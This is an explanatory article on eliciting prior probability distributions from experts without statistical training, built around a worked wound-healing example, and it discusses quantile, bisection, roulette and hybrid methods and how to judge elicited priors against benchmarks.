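# Eliciting priors from experts without statistical training

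## What is the expert being asked for, and why is it hard without statistical training?

Prior elicitation means questioning an expert and turning the answers into a probability distribution. It is used in Bayesian statistics, where an analysis starts from someone's belief about an unknown quantity and revises that belief as data come in. Research on how to do it goes back to the 1960s, according to *Prior knowledge elicitation*, a review of the field by Mikkola, Martin and colleagues (2021). Elicitation is most needed when data are scarce, such as when few patients have taken a new drug or a security system has never failed. The starting belief then largely determines the result, because there is little data to correct it (Falconer, Frank and colleagues, 2022, *Methods for Eliciting Informative Prior Distributions*).

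A health economist wants to know what proportion of a certain type of wound heals within six months. There is no trial to consult, so the economist asks a nurse who treats these wounds. The proportion is a parameter, a fixed but unknown number in a statistical model. A single best guess of 60 per cent would not show how far off the nurse thinks it might be, so the economist needs a prior, which is a probability distribution for the proportion, held before anyone looks at the new data. Updating the prior with data gives another distribution, the posterior.

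A prior can be described by its quantiles. A quantile is a value that the quantity falls below with a stated probability. The quartiles are the quantiles for 25, 50 and 75 per cent, and the middle one is the median. If the nurse's quartiles are about 0.52, 0.60 and 0.69, she thinks the true proportion is as likely to be above 0.60 as below it. She gives it a one in four chance of being below 0.52 and the same chance of being above 0.69.

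The nurse is invented, but researchers do ask experts such questions. *Developing a reference protocol for structured expert elicitation in health-care decision-making* (Bojke, Soares and colleagues, 2021) describes a cost-effectiveness study of wound care in which researchers asked experts what proportion of wounds would heal by six months, and then what proportion of those still open would heal between six and twelve months.

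### The beta distribution, and a belief worth fifteen patients

Three quartiles do not yet make a distribution. Somebody has to choose a curve that fits them, and for a proportion the usual choice is a beta distribution. This is a family of curves on the interval from 0 to 1, with two positive numbers, a and b, that set the shape. The height of the curve at a value θ is proportional to

θ^(a−1) × (1−θ)^(b−1)

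and the mean is a/(a+b). When a and b are both above 1 the curve has a single hump. When both are below 1 it is U-shaped, with its peaks at the two ends. Beta(9,6) has a hump, a mean of 0.60 and quartiles of about 0.52, 0.60 and 0.69, so it matches the nurse's belief.

The numbers 9 and 6 can also be read as counts of patients because of Bayes' rule, under which the posterior is proportional to the prior multiplied by the likelihood. The likelihood is the probability of the observed data for each possible θ. If s out of n new patients heal, it is proportional to θ^s × (1−θ)^(n−s). Multiplying this by the beta curve adds the exponents, so the posterior is Beta(a+s, b+n−s). Each healed patient adds one to a, and each unhealed patient adds one to b. Using Beta(9,6) as the prior is therefore much as if the nurse had supplied records of 15 patients, 9 of whom healed.

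Suppose 15 new patients arrive and only 6 heal. The posterior is Beta(15,15), with a mean of 0.50, exactly halfway between the nurse's 0.60 and the 0.40 in the data. Had there been 150 new patients with 60 healed, the posterior would be Beta(69,96), with a mean of 0.42, and the nurse's opinion would hardly matter. (The figure of 15 is approximate because it depends on where one starts counting. From a flat curve, Beta(1,1), it takes 13 patients to arrive at Beta(9,6).)

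This weight depends far more on the distance between the outer quartiles than on the median. Quartiles of 0.56, 0.60 and 0.64 would fit Beta(36,24), which carries about as much weight as data from 60 patients. The nurse would quadruple the influence of her opinion on the result by moving two of her answers four or five percentage points, and her work with patients would not have taught her to notice this.

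### Two kinds of expertise

Falconer and colleagues distinguish the expert, who knows the subject, from the facilitator, who asks the questions, and the analyst, who turns the answers into a distribution. One person may be both facilitator and analyst, and Mikkola and colleagues note that software can replace the facilitator. The expert still has the central task, which requires both substantive expertise, meaning knowledge of the subject (here, wounds and how they heal), and normative expertise, meaning skill in expressing that knowledge as probabilities.

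The nurse has the first and probably not much of the second, which is normal in health care. Bojke and colleagues reviewed cost-effectiveness studies that used elicitation and found that the researchers had recruited health professionals almost exclusively. Several teams acknowledged that their experts might have limited quantitative skills. Elicitation is also common in engineering and meteorology, where experts are more likely to have quantitative training.

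The same group turned its findings into guidance for the bodies that assess new treatments. In *Reference Case Methods for Expert Elicitation in Health Care Decision Making*, Bojke, Soares and colleagues (2021) advise organisers to recruit for substantive expertise and to build normative skill in a training session. One reason is that they want at least five experts on a panel, and a rare disease may have hardly that many clinicians with relevant experience, so screening for statistical ability could leave too few. Normative skill is also quicker to teach. A facilitator can explain a quartile in an afternoon, but the economist needs knowledge that clinicians gain over years of watching wounds heal.

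A large company can partly offset experts' lack of statistical training by adding a statistician to the panel. Dallow, Best and Montague (2017) report in *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation* that GlaxoSmithKline typically includes one who knows the project, alongside the physicians and scientists. The other experts must still give their own judgments.

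### Where the answers go wrong

Mikkola and colleagues observe that most people cannot express what they know in probabilities, but will produce numbers if asked, perhaps after very superficial thought. These numbers look the same as those from someone with normative expertise, so it takes some checking to find out that they do not mean what the analyst thinks they mean.

GlaxoSmithKline elicited priors from experts for more than 30 studies in 2015 and 2016. It wanted priors for the true effect of a drug to calculate the probability that the next trial would succeed. The experts first reviewed a dossier of the evidence. Each then gave a prior without seeing anyone else's, and the group discussed the differences. Finally, they tried to agree on the distribution that a rational outsider might hold after listening to them all.

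In the pilot sessions, the facilitators asked experts for quartiles. Dallow and colleagues report that some experts did not have a good grasp of the term, and that their answers sometimes led to U-shaped distributions, which on review did not represent their beliefs at all. The article does not record what these experts thought a quartile was, but one likely misreading is that the lower and upper quartiles are the lowest and highest values the expert can imagine. Suppose the nurse makes this mistake and gives quartiles of 0.10 and 0.95, with a median of 0.60. By definition, a quarter of her probability then lies below 0.10 and another quarter above 0.95. The resulting distribution puts half its probability in two narrow ranges she meant to rule out, and it dips in the middle, where she thinks the true value is.

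Explanation beforehand cleared up some, but not all, of these misunderstandings at GlaxoSmithKline, and the company came to prefer the roulette method, in which experts build a histogram out of chips. A later task force of ISPOR, a professional society for health economics and outcomes research, similarly advises against relying on quantile questions where experts have limited normative skill and there is little opportunity to train them (Soares, Colson and colleagues, 2024, *Recommendations on the Use of Structured Expert Elicitation Protocols*). This advice is a judgement about feasibility, and the task force offers no new experiment to support it.

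A little statistical training can also distort an expert's answers. Dallow and colleagues found that experts often felt obliged to give a symmetrical, bell-shaped distribution because they had seen so many in statistics courses. The form of the question caused other distortions, because standard methods assume a single peak. This does not suit an expert who thinks a drug may well do nothing but will have a strong effect if it works. Such experts tended to shift the whole curve towards good results to keep it from covering harmful effects they thought implausible. A distribution with two peaks often suited them better.

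A second, subtler difficulty is that even careful experts can confuse variation with uncertainty. A prior for the healing proportion should represent uncertainty about one number, the long-run share of wounds that heal. But the nurse remembers that some months were better than others, and that some wounds closed in weeks while others never did. Bojke and colleagues warn that experts who reflect on their own experience may report this variability between patients instead of their uncertainty about the average.

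Suppose the nurse treats ten such patients a month and the true proportion is 0.60. By chance alone, the monthly proportion will vary, with quartiles of about 0.5 and 0.7. If she mistakenly gives these as the quartiles of her belief about the true proportion, the matching curve is close to Beta(6,4), which carries as much weight as data from ten patients. It would carry that weight whether she had been in the job for one month or twenty years, so the analysis would leave out everything she had learned from her other patients.

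In Dallow and colleagues' work on drug trials, experts struggled with the idea of a "true" treatment effect, and their priors included the chance error of an ordinary trial. To help, the facilitators described the true effect as the result of a trial of infinite size. Some experts also gave the effect they hoped to see, especially in early studies with little or no data, so the facilitators had to listen for this in the experts' reasoning.

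The third difficulty lies in the models. A proportion of healed wounds is something a nurse can picture. Many models run on parameters that nobody has ever seen, such as the hazard, which for wounds is the rate at which those still open are healing at a given moment. Ask the nurse for the monthly hazard and she will have nothing to go on. Yet she has, in effect, already supplied it. If the hazard stays constant over time, Bojke and colleagues show, it equals

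λ = −ln(1−π) / t

where π is the proportion healed by time t. With π at 0.60 and t at six months, λ comes to about 0.15 a month. The formula always rises with π, so her three quartiles convert one by one, to about 0.12, 0.15 and 0.20. The arithmetic is easy for the analyst. The assumption of a constant hazard is less innocent, and it is one reason to ask separately about the second six months.

Other parameters are even further from anything a person could observe. The Weibull distribution, a common model for the time until an event, has a scale parameter. In an example Bojke and colleagues discuss, an engineering researcher thought this parameter was too hard to interpret, so he asked his experts for the median survival time instead. Mikkola and colleagues give the extreme case of a Bayesian neural network, which has thousands of parameters with no interpretation, unlike the weight of a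 star, which has a meaning outside any model.

For health care, Bojke and colleagues say that facilitators should not ask directly for ratios or for complex parameters such as regression coefficients (the numbers in a model that link an outcome to, say, a patient's age). They prefer simple quantities that the expert could observe. They acknowledge that empirical evidence for this preference is lacking, but it seems hard to dispute, since an expert who cannot picture a quantity has no experience of it to report.

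Anchoring and overconfidence also make the task harder, and statistical training does not reliably remove them. Experts who anchor fix on an initial value, such as a figure the facilitator happened to mention, and adjust too little away from it. Overconfidence leads them to give ranges that are too narrow. In studies that Falconer and colleagues cite, as few as 65 per cent of the intervals that experts had given as 95 per cent certain contained the true value.

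### Direct, indirect and graphical methods

There are several ways to question the nurse, and they differ in how much normative expertise they call for. Falconer and colleagues sort them into direct, indirect and graphical methods. (They add a further class that draws on data from past research and needs little or no input from an expert.)

In direct elicitation, the most common kind, the facilitator asks for features of the distribution itself. For example, the facilitator might ask for the probability that fewer than half of these wounds heal, or for the value that the true proportion is equally likely to be above or below. The expert must understand these as questions about probability, so the first two difficulties apply in full.

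Indirect elicitation starts from judgements that people make more easily. The facilitator might offer the nurse a choice between two bets, ask which of two kinds of wound is more likely to heal, or have her rank several kinds. The analyst then works back from her answers to a prior. The expert doesn't need to learn what a quantile is, but the analyst instead needs a strong grasp of the subject to set up useful comparisons, as Falconer and colleagues note. Some problems also can't be divided into types that anyone could rank.

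Graphical methods show the expert a picture. She may stack chips into a histogram, move sliders and watch a curve change, or look at simulated sets of patients and pick out the ones that resemble her own. The picture gives immediate feedback, but somebody still has to read it critically. In a worked example from Falconer and colleagues, the user places chips to represent a belief about a proportion, and the software picks a gamma distribution as a good fit, although a gamma distribution gives some probability to impossible values above one. Graphical methods also overlap with direct and indirect elicitation. An expert who stacks chips is directly stating a probability for each interval. One who picks out realistic sets of patients is making an indirect judgement and need not think about probability.

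## How can anyone tell whether an elicited prior is accurate?

An elicited prior can be wrong in two ways. A nurse asked about wounds may be mistaken about them, or she may know a good deal about them but give numbers that don't reflect what she knows. Researchers have judged priors by three standards: whether the prior matches what the expert believes, whether it agrees with the true value of the quantity, and whether it matches the posterior that follows from observations an experimenter has shown to the person answering. Some of these standards separate the two errors better than others.

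### What the expert believes

According to Mikkola and colleagues, an ideal method would accurately reproduce the expert's knowledge. By this standard, Beta(9,6) is an accurate prior if the nurse holds every probability the curve implies, even if the true proportion turns out to be 0.35.

Only the nurse can judge whether the curve matches her belief. The facilitator can help by telling her what her answers imply, for instance that a proportion between 0.52 and 0.69 is as likely as one outside that range, and asking whether she agrees. At GlaxoSmithKline, such a review exposed the U-shaped distributions. Small errors are harder to catch, because the nurse might just as readily accept lower and upper quartiles of 0.54 and 0.66, which fit Beta(18,12) and would double the weight of her opinion.

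An analyst cannot always check a prior by asking an expert whether it matches what they believe. As O'Hagan points out in *Expert Knowledge Elicitation* (2019), a distribution made by averaging several experts' priors is not the belief of any individual.

All this assumes that the nurse had a belief before anyone questioned her, but she may construct one only when asked. *Belief Assessment*, a paper on decision analysts' techniques, says that a person constructs a subjective probability by first forming a belief, which takes reasoning as well as judgement, and then judging how probable it is. The paper describes analysts' procedures for the first step as underdeveloped. A nurse who has never wondered what share of wounds heal within six months must work out a distribution on the spot from her memories of patients.

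If people construct their answers when asked, the question may shape the answer. O'Hagan tested this on participants in his training courses, using the 2011 census of England and Wales. He asked for the probability that more than 8 million people had given their religion as Muslim, and for the probability that more than 2 million had. The order was random, and about 90 people answered each version. Those who started with 8 million gave higher average probabilities on both questions. This pattern held in all ten courses, except that it reversed on one question in one course.

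Psychologists call this anchoring and treat it as a bias, which suggests that the first number moved people's answers away from what they really thought. But the result is equally consistent with their having had no settled probability in the first place. The participants were not census experts, however, and a nurse may hold firmer views about her own patients.

If the nurse had no belief before the elicitation, the prior can't be checked against one. The facilitator can still ask whether she stands by her answers after reviewing the evidence and seeing what her answers imply, and whether she would answer much the same if the question were put in another form. This is a weaker test, though it would still have caught the U-shaped curves. It does not help when two methods produce different priors from the same nurse and she finds both acceptable. To choose between the methods, a researcher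 needs a benchmark that does not depend on the nurse's judgment.

### Questions with known answers

One such benchmark is the true value of a quantity, which the analyst knows and the expert does not. Researchers often use almanac questions, which ask for facts such as the lengths of rivers or the populations of cities. Seed questions are closer to the expert's work. For example, the nurse might estimate the proportion of wounds that healed in a clinic whose records she has not seen.

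A single answer is little evidence of accuracy, because the true value should fall outside even a well-judged pair of lower and upper quartiles half the time. The analyst therefore asks several questions and counts how many true values lie between the quartiles. With ten questions, about five should. If only two do, the analyst has some reason for suspicion, since a well-calibrated expert would do that badly about 5 per cent of the time. But ten questions can easily fail to identify an expert whose ranges are too narrow. An expert whose ranges caught only a third of true values in the long run would score two or fewer just 30 per cent of the time.

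One established procedure, the Cooke protocol, includes seed questions, whose answers the analyst already knows, in the elicitation. The analyst combines the experts' distributions and gives more weight to those who did better on the seed questions. According to O'Hagan, analyses of past applications show that this performs better than weighting all experts equally. Those analyses had to test the weights on further seed questions because the true values of the quantities being studied were not available. How well the result applies to the real questions depends on how closely the seed questions resemble them.

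The choice of questions can also make experts look worse than they are. O'Hagan suggests that researchers may unconsciously pick facts that are interesting because they are surprising, and the true value will then often fall outside a reasonable person's range. This may partly explain the low hit rates that gave experts a reputation for overconfidence. Another possible reason is that people find it hard to judge what 95 per cent means. In another of his course exercises, participants imagined driving a customer to Heathrow on a Friday evening. Some first gave a journey time that they were 95 per cent confident of not exceeding, and others first gave one they were "almost sure" of not exceeding. Both groups averaged about 90 minutes. This was one small sample, but it suggests that people asked for a 95 per cent limit may simply give a value they think is very unlikely to be exceeded.

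A more serious problem is that if the nurse's range does not contain the clinic's figure, she may have treated unusual patients, or she may have had a good idea of the figure and misunderstood the question about quartiles. This is one of several objections in *Supplementary material 2*, the design document for experiments that Bojke and colleagues ran at the University of York. Another is that almanac questions call for a different sort of thinking. Someone who knows how long a spacecraft takes to reach Mars can work out roughly how far away the planet is, whereas the nurse's knowledge of healing comes mostly from watching a sample of patients that may be unrepresentative.

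Assigning experts to elicitation methods at random would tend to even out differences in their knowledge, so any remaining gap in performance would be due to the methods. But the York document warns that the sample might have to be prohibitively large. O'Hagan sees a similar problem with comparing complete elicitation protocols. A fair comparison would need many genuine experts, assigned at random and asked about many quantities in their own field, but the true values of such quantities rarely become known. He therefore thinks it impossible to say which of the leading protocols is the most accurate.

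### Data that the experimenter has shown

The York researchers avoided the problem by controlling what their participants knew. They adapted a 2002 experiment by Wang in which people learned about a simulated world by playing a game of cat and mouse. In the York version, students of medicine, nursing and midwifery played clinicians. On each simulated day they gave a pill to a group of patients and saw how many got relief. Afterwards they gave a distribution for the proportion of the whole population who would get relief. The pill and the disease were fictitious, so nobody could bring outside knowledge to the task.

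An experimenter who supplies all of a participant's evidence can use Bayes' rule to calculate what that participant ought to believe. Suppose someone starts from a flat prior, Beta(1,1), and sees 13 patients, of whom 8 recover. The correct distribution is then Beta(9,6). If the participant's answers produce Beta(18,12) instead, the participant must have mishandled the evidence or expressed their belief badly, since they had no other experience to draw on.

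A second advantage is that the experimenter can compare the width of a single elicited distribution with the width of the correct posterior. A true value is only a single number, so it takes many questions to find out from true values whether an expert's ranges are too narrow.

The calculation requires a starting point, and participants may begin with different priors. To reduce this problem, the York researchers first told everyone about a small earlier study in which two of three patients got relief on one pill and one of three got relief on the other.

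However, the benchmark is what the participant should believe, which may differ from what he or she does believe. Someone who remembers the last clinic day more vividly than the rest may form a biased belief and then express it perfectly. The York document defines normative expertise to include both learning from observations and expressing the resulting beliefs as probabilities. The method can therefore separate a lack of evidence from poor use of it, but it can't separate poor learning from poor expression.

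The benchmark also depends on a statistical model that the participant may reasonably doubt. If the simulation uses the same success rate every day, a participant who suspects that the rate varies will give a wider distribution than the correct one. The experimenter will record this caution as underconfidence, although it would often be wise in a real clinic.

The experiment also leaves out much of a real expert's situation. The York document acknowledges that clinicians also learn from published research and from colleagues, and that the consequences of a wrong decision may make them more cautious. The researchers varied the number of patients between 6 and 13 a day to make an exact tally harder to keep, but the students still answered soon after seeing the data. The nurse would be drawing on years of patients, and an experiment of this kind will not show whether she mainly remembers the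 striking cases.

### Three measures of error

Once the analyst has a correct distribution, they can measure how far the elicited one is from it. Bias is the elicited mean minus the correct mean. The standard deviation ratio is the elicited standard deviation divided by the correct one. A ratio below 1 indicates overconfidence, and one above 1 indicates underconfidence.

Kullback–Leibler divergence combines errors of position, spread and shape in one number. If p is the height of the correct curve at θ and q is the height of the elicited curve, it equals

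∫ p(θ) ln( p(θ) / q(θ) ) dθ

The divergence of the elicited distribution from the correct one measures the information lost by using the elicited distribution instead. It is zero when the two are identical and has no upper limit.

Suppose that Beta(9,6) is correct and the participant's answers give Beta(18,12). Both means are 0.60, so the bias is zero. The standard deviation is 0.088 for the elicited distribution and 0.122 for the correct one, a ratio of about 0.72. The divergence is 0.16, which is hard to interpret alone, so the table includes two other mistaken priors for comparison.

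| Elicited prior | Error | Bias | Ratio of standard deviations | Divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(18,12) | Twice the proper weight | 0 | 0.72 | 0.16 |
| Beta(4.5,3) | Half the proper weight | 0 | 1.37 | 0.11 |
| Beta(8,7) | One patient in 15 moved from healed to unhealed | −0.07 | 1.02 | 0.15 |

Doubling the weight of the evidence produces about the same divergence as putting the mean almost seven percentage points too low, and a larger divergence than halving the weight. The integral averages over values that are plausible under the correct curve, so the divergence is large when the elicited curve gives some of them very little probability, and infinite when it gives them none.

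Swapping p and q lowers the divergence for Beta(18,12) from 0.16 to 0.10, so a reader who compares two studies needs to check that both calculated it in the same direction. Biases can cancel out when researchers average them over many people. If one participant is ten points too high and another is ten points too low, their average bias is zero, so it is worth averaging the sizes of the errors as well.

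### How much accuracy a decision needs

How much the overconfidence in Beta(18,12) matters depends on how the economist uses the prior. If there will be no more data, the decision rests on the prior alone. The error is then harmless if only the average healing rate counts, because Beta(18,12) and Beta(9,6) both have a mean of 0.60. But it matters if the economist cares about the risk that fewer than half of wounds heal, which is 21 per cent under Beta(9,6) and 13 per cent under Beta(18,12).

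Suppose that 10 new patients arrive and 4 of them heal. The correct prior gives a posterior mean of 0.52 and the overconfident one gives 0.55. If 40 of 100 heal, the means are about 0.43 and 0.45. If 400 of 1,000 heal, they are 0.403 and 0.406, so the error in the prior has almost no effect on the mean.

The gap does not shrink from the start, however. When 40 per cent of n new patients heal, the difference between the two posterior means is

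3n / ((n+15)(n+30))

The distortion from overconfidence is zero when n is zero, peaks at 0.034 at about 21 patients, and then declines. The peak occurs when the new sample is about as large as the imaginary samples of 15 and 30 patients that the two priors represent. Elicitation is also most needed in small studies like these.

A gap of three percentage points between the two posterior means changes the decision to buy a dressing only if the threshold for buying it falls between them. After ten patients, both means are above a threshold of 50% of wounds healed, but only one is above a threshold of 54%.

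O'Hagan therefore advises against spending the same effort on every quantity. If the data will be strong, careful elicitation may be necessary for only a few parameters, or for none. Guidance from the European Food Safety Authority describes a way to identify the quantities that matter. The analysts roughly estimate each quantity and its range, then run their decision model with every quantity at its estimate. Next, they move one quantity at a time to each end of its range. They then ask the experts about the quantities that noticeably change the output.

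### When more data do not wash out the prior

Hypothesis tests can be an exception. Many Bayesian researchers test for an effect by calculating a Bayes factor, which is the probability of the data if there is an effect divided by their probability if there is none. A Bayes factor of 6 means the data are six times as likely if the effect exists as if it doesn't. Since an effect could have many sizes, the analyst averages the probability of the data over all of them, using the prior as the weights.

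More data show more clearly how large the effect is, but the Bayes factor still depends on how much weight the prior gave to that size. Suppose the economist tests whether a new dressing changes an established healing rate of 0.50, and the true rate with the dressing is 0.40. The curve of a Beta(9,6) prior is about 2.4 times as high at 0.40 as that of a Beta(18,12) prior. As patients accumulate, the Bayes factor from the first prior therefore settles at about 2.4 times that from the second.

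In *Expert agreement in prior elicitation and its effects on Bayesian inference*, Stefan, Katsimpokis and colleagues (2022) examined how much such differences matter in practice. They questioned two social psychologists, two cognitive neuroscientists and two developmental psychologists at the University of Amsterdam. Each expert used the roulette method, with ten intervals from 0 to 1, to describe the small-to-medium effects typical of their field. Software fitted a curve, which the expert could then adjust. Each expert did this once for correlations and once for Cohen's δ, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation.

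The team applied the six pairs of priors, together with standard default priors, to 1,710 published results, half of them correlations and half t-tests, which compare averages. For most pairs of priors, the two Bayes factors favoured the same hypothesis in over 90 per cent of tests. One social psychologist expected much smaller effects than the others, and agreement with this expert fell as low as 77.5 per cent for correlations and 87.7 per cent for t-tests.

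Agreement was lower on the strength of the evidence. The team counted a Bayes factor above 10 or below 1/10 as strong. Several pairs of priors agreed on whether the evidence was strong in at most 80 per cent of tests, and pairs that included the outlying expert agreed in as few as 47 per cent. But no two priors produced strong evidence for opposite conclusions. The largest numerical differences arose where the evidence was overwhelming. For a correlation of 0.3 in a sample of 260, one expert's prior gave a Bayes factor of 110,157 and another's gave 60,436, but researchers would act the same way on either.

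The outlier shows how hard it is to judge a prior from the curve alone. Stefan and colleagues note that this expert may have had different information, held a minority opinion or misunderstood the task. The expert's prior for correlations was a beta distribution with a mean of about 0.03, and over 90 per cent of it lay in the lowest of the ten intervals. The chips could not have shown its shape within that interval, so the shape must have come from the software or from later adjustments.

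The study had only six experts, all from one university, and asked them an unusually general question. Stefan and colleagues suggest that experts might be more certain and disagree less about a specific effect in a specific experiment. The correlations also came from journals of personnel and applied psychology, which were not the experts' fields. Priors that agree with one another can also all be wrong. In their priors for a small-to-medium δ, three of the six experts put more than 70 per cent of the probability above 0.5, which is already a medium effect by the usual convention.

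## How are quantile and histogram questions turned into a distribution?

An elicited curve contains more detail than the expert supplied. Morris, Oakley and Crowe (2014) explain in *A web-based tool for eliciting probability distributions from experts* that, in most direct methods, the expert makes a small number of probability judgements and the facilitator fits a distribution to them.

A mean and a standard deviation would determine a beta distribution, but facilitators rarely ask for them because people judge them badly. Dstl's *The probabilistic elicitation of subjective data* (2014), a guide from the UK's defence research laboratory, summarises experiments from the 1960s. In one, people looked for a few seconds at grids of 400 red and blue squares and estimated the proportion that were red. The average estimate in this and similar experiments was usually within 5 per cent of the truth.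 People also estimated medians fairly well, but in lopsided samples they put the mean too close to the median, and they struggled to estimate variances. As the guide notes, this evidence is indirect, because these people had just looked at data and an expert usually has none.

### Fixing the value or fixing the probability

Each answer to a direct question gives a point on the cumulative curve, F(x), which is the probability that the quantity lies below x. The facilitator can fix the value and ask for the probability: "What is the chance that fewer than 52 per cent of these wounds heal?" The facilitator can also fix the probability and ask for the value: "Name a percentage that the true figure has a one in four chance of falling below." If the nurse answers 25 per cent to the first question, she should answer 52 per cent to the second, because both answers give the same point on the curve.

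The two questions are not equally natural, however. When the facilitator fixes the value, the nurse has to put a number on her confidence. She can also infer something about what the facilitator considers plausible, which can anchor her answer. When the facilitator fixes the probability, she can answer in percentages of healed wounds, which she knows, but she has to keep "one in four" in mind while she searches for the value.

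Health economists have used both. Soares, Sharples and colleagues (2018), in *Experiences of Structured Elicitation for Model-Based Cost-Effectiveness Analyses*, reviewed 21 applications, of which ten fixed the values and seven fixed the probabilities. The researchers justified their choices by pilot exercises, earlier use in the field and claims that one format was easier for experts. (Experiments on which format is more accurate come later.)

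### Plausible bounds

The facilitator usually begins by asking, "What are the lowest and highest percentages of these wounds that could plausibly heal within six months?" Suppose the nurse answers 30 and 90. The software needs these limits to draw its bars and grids, and because the facilitator asks for them first, she has not yet named a central figure to anchor on.

The range an expert should give depends on how this question is worded. Users of MATCH, the web tool that Morris and colleagues built, should be certain that the quantity will not lie outside the range (MATCH's *Uncertainty Elicitation Tool*). Under Dstl's script, experts give limits that the quantity is "very, very unlikely" to cross. If the nurse's belief is Beta(9,6), she gives about a 1 per cent chance to values outside 30 to 90, so her answer fits Dstl's wording but not MATCH's.

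A loose answer can distort the distribution if the software treats it as a hard limit. When the limits are not 0 and 1, MATCH fits a scaled beta distribution, which is a beta curve squeezed between the limits, with zero probability outside them. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so no amount of data can raise a prior probability of zero. With a lower limit of 30 per cent, the posterior would lie entirely above 30 per cent even if only 20 per cent of several thousand new patients healed. For a proportion, the analyst can avoid this by entering 0 and 1 as the limits, whatever range the nurse finds plausible.

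### Bisection

In the bisection method, the facilitator next asks for the median, "At what percentage do you think the true figure is equally likely to be higher or lower?" The nurse says 60. The facilitator then asks for the lower quartile, "Suppose the true figure is below 60. Where would you divide that lower part so that the figure is equally likely to be on either side?" She says 52. The facilitator asks the same about the part above 60, and she says 69.

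The expert can give quartiles without hearing the word "quartile". In MATCH, she drags a divider along a coloured bar until both colours seem equally likely to contain the true figure. Dstl suggests she imagine staking £10 on one part of the range, and choose the dividing point so that she would be equally happy to bet on either part. The task is still unfamiliar, though. When Dstl tried bisection on four of its own analysts in 2011, asking for the road distance from Wembley Stadium to Old Trafford, they struggled at first to understand what they had to judge for the lower and upper quartiles.

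At the end, the facilitator checks that the nurse's answers are consistent. She has divided the scale into four parts at 52, 60 and 69, and all four should seem equally likely to her. If they don't, she revises her answers.

This check is needed because each quartile depends on the median, and following Dstl's guide can produce the wrong median. To avoid confusing the expert, the guide recommends asking for the "most likely" value and recording it as the median. This does little harm for the healing rate, since Beta(9,6) peaks at 0.615 and has its median at 0.604. But suppose the facilitator asks what proportion of wounds become infected, and the nurse's belief is Beta(2,8), a lopsided curve with its peak at 0.125 and its median at 0.18. She gives 12.5 per cent as the most likely value, and the facilitator records it as the median, although she thinks there is a 69 per cent chance that the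 true figure is higher.

The facilitator now asks her to split the range on each side of 12.5 per cent into two equally likely parts, which she does correctly, at about 8 and 23 per cent. The analyst records quartiles of 0.08, 0.125 and 0.23. Because of one wrong word, all three are lower than the quartiles of her belief, which are 0.11, 0.18 and 0.27. The final check should expose the mistake, because she will find each of the two upper parts about twice as likely as each of the two lower ones.

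The tertile method makes later answers depend less on the median. After giving the median, the expert is asked for two values that divide the whole range into three equally likely parts. For the nurse's healing rate, these would be about 55 and 66 per cent. Because these values don't subdivide the ranges on either side of the median, a bad median is more likely to contradict them.

Hahn, in *Re-examining informative prior elicitation through the lens of MCMC*, objects more generally to procedures that force later answers to agree with earlier ones. They assume that the earlier answers were right, so an initial mistake may spoil the rest even if the expert tries to correct it. Hahn instead proposes dividing the scale into intervals and asking for the odds of each interval against every other. Each interval's odds against the others give one complete set of probabilities, and the analyst averages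 the sets, so no single answer is treated as correct. This method requires more questions, with 6 comparisons for four intervals and 45 for ten.

### The roulette method

For the roulette method, the facilitator draws a grid with the scale from 0 to 100 per cent along the bottom, divided into ten columns or "bins". The nurse gets 20 chips. "Each chip is worth 5 per cent. Put more chips where you think the true figure is more likely to be, and use them all." If she follows Beta(9,6) as closely as whole chips allow, she places them like this:

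| Percentage of wounds healed | Chips | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 to 40 | 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 40 to 50 | 3 | 15% | 20% |
| 50 to 60 | 5 | 25% | 45% |
| 60 to 70 | 6 | 30% | 75% |
| 70 to 80 | 4 | 20% | 95% |
| 80 to 90 | 1 | 5% | 100% |

The columns are fixed intervals, so the values are set in advance and the nurse supplies the probabilities, without having to state any of them. The running total across the columns gives the points on the cumulative curve.

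Higgins, Green and colleagues (2013), in *How Does Reviewing the Evidence Change Veterinary Surgeons' Beliefs Regarding the Treatment*, used real coins for this procedure. They gave each veterinary surgeon 20 five-pence pieces, a laminated sheet, and adhesive putty that made the coins easy to move. The vets used the coins to show their beliefs about the difference in cure rates between two treatments for footrot in sheep, in steps of five percentage points. The researchers first showed them six example histograms, two favouring each treatment and two undecided, to avoid pulling them in one direction, and then put the examples out of sight. Once a vet had finished, the facilitator explained in words what the histogram meant and invited changes. For the nurse, such feedback might be: "You have put 15 of your 20 chips between 50 and 80, so you think there is a 75 per cent chance that the true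 figure is in that range."

Each chip is worth 5 per cent, so that is the smallest probability, other than zero, that she can give to a column. She thinks there is about a 0.8 per cent chance that fewer than 30 per cent of wounds heal, but she has to enter either zero or 5 per cent, which is about six times too high. In *A comparison of two methods for expert elicitation in health technology assessments* (Grigore, Peters and colleagues, 2016), one clinician who tried the method with 20 crosses on a form gave up, protesting that "It can't be done with 20 crosses!" More chips would allow finer answers but make the task more tedious. Dstl suggests between ten and 20, and MATCH lets the facilitator choose any number.

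An empty column is ambiguous, because the nurse may think those values are impossible or just too unlikely to deserve a whole chip. SHELF's *roulette*, the documentation of an early version of the SHELF software, describes a setting that makes the fit ignore empty columns and the highest column with chips in it. With that setting, the nurse's running total of 100 per cent at 90 is not taken to mean that higher values are impossible.

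Wide columns also lose detail. An expert who is sure that the figure lies between 61 and 63 per cent can only put all 20 chips on 60 to 70, as would an expert who is sure only that it lies somewhere in that column. This limit affected the outlying social psychologist in Stefan and colleagues' study.

The choice of columns may influence the answer. Falconer and colleagues describe a bias called range frequency, in which people spread probability too evenly over the categories they see, giving too little to likely categories and too much to unlikely ones. If the nurse has this tendency, a grid with many columns far from 60 per cent will make her prior wider than a grid with few such columns.

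### The hybrid method

In the hybrid method that Grigore and colleagues used, the expert names three values and then gives four probabilities. The facilitator asks the nurse for the lowest, highest and most likely percentage of wounds that heal. She says 30, 90 and 60. The software splits the distance from the lowest to the most likely value in half, and does the same above it. If L, M and H are the three values, the dividing points are

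(L+M)/2, M and (M+H)/2

or 45, 60 and 75 per cent. The facilitator then asks: "What is the probability that the true figure lies between 30 and 45? Between 45 and 60? Between 60 and 75? Between 75 and 90?" The four answers must add up to 100.

If the nurse's beliefs matched Beta(9,6) exactly, her answers would be about 12, 37, 40 and 11 per cent. Few people think in such precise numbers, so she might well round them to 10, 40, 40 and 10. Her running totals would then be 10 per cent at 45, 50 per cent at 60 and 90 per cent at 75.

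Grigore and colleagues took the four-interval version from work that Leal, Wordsworth and colleagues describe in *Eliciting Expert Opinion for Economic Models*. Leal's team had found the more complex techniques in the literature difficult to use in practice. Soares and colleagues report that in the team's pilot tests, six intervals produced very narrow ranges and overlapping intervals confused the experts.

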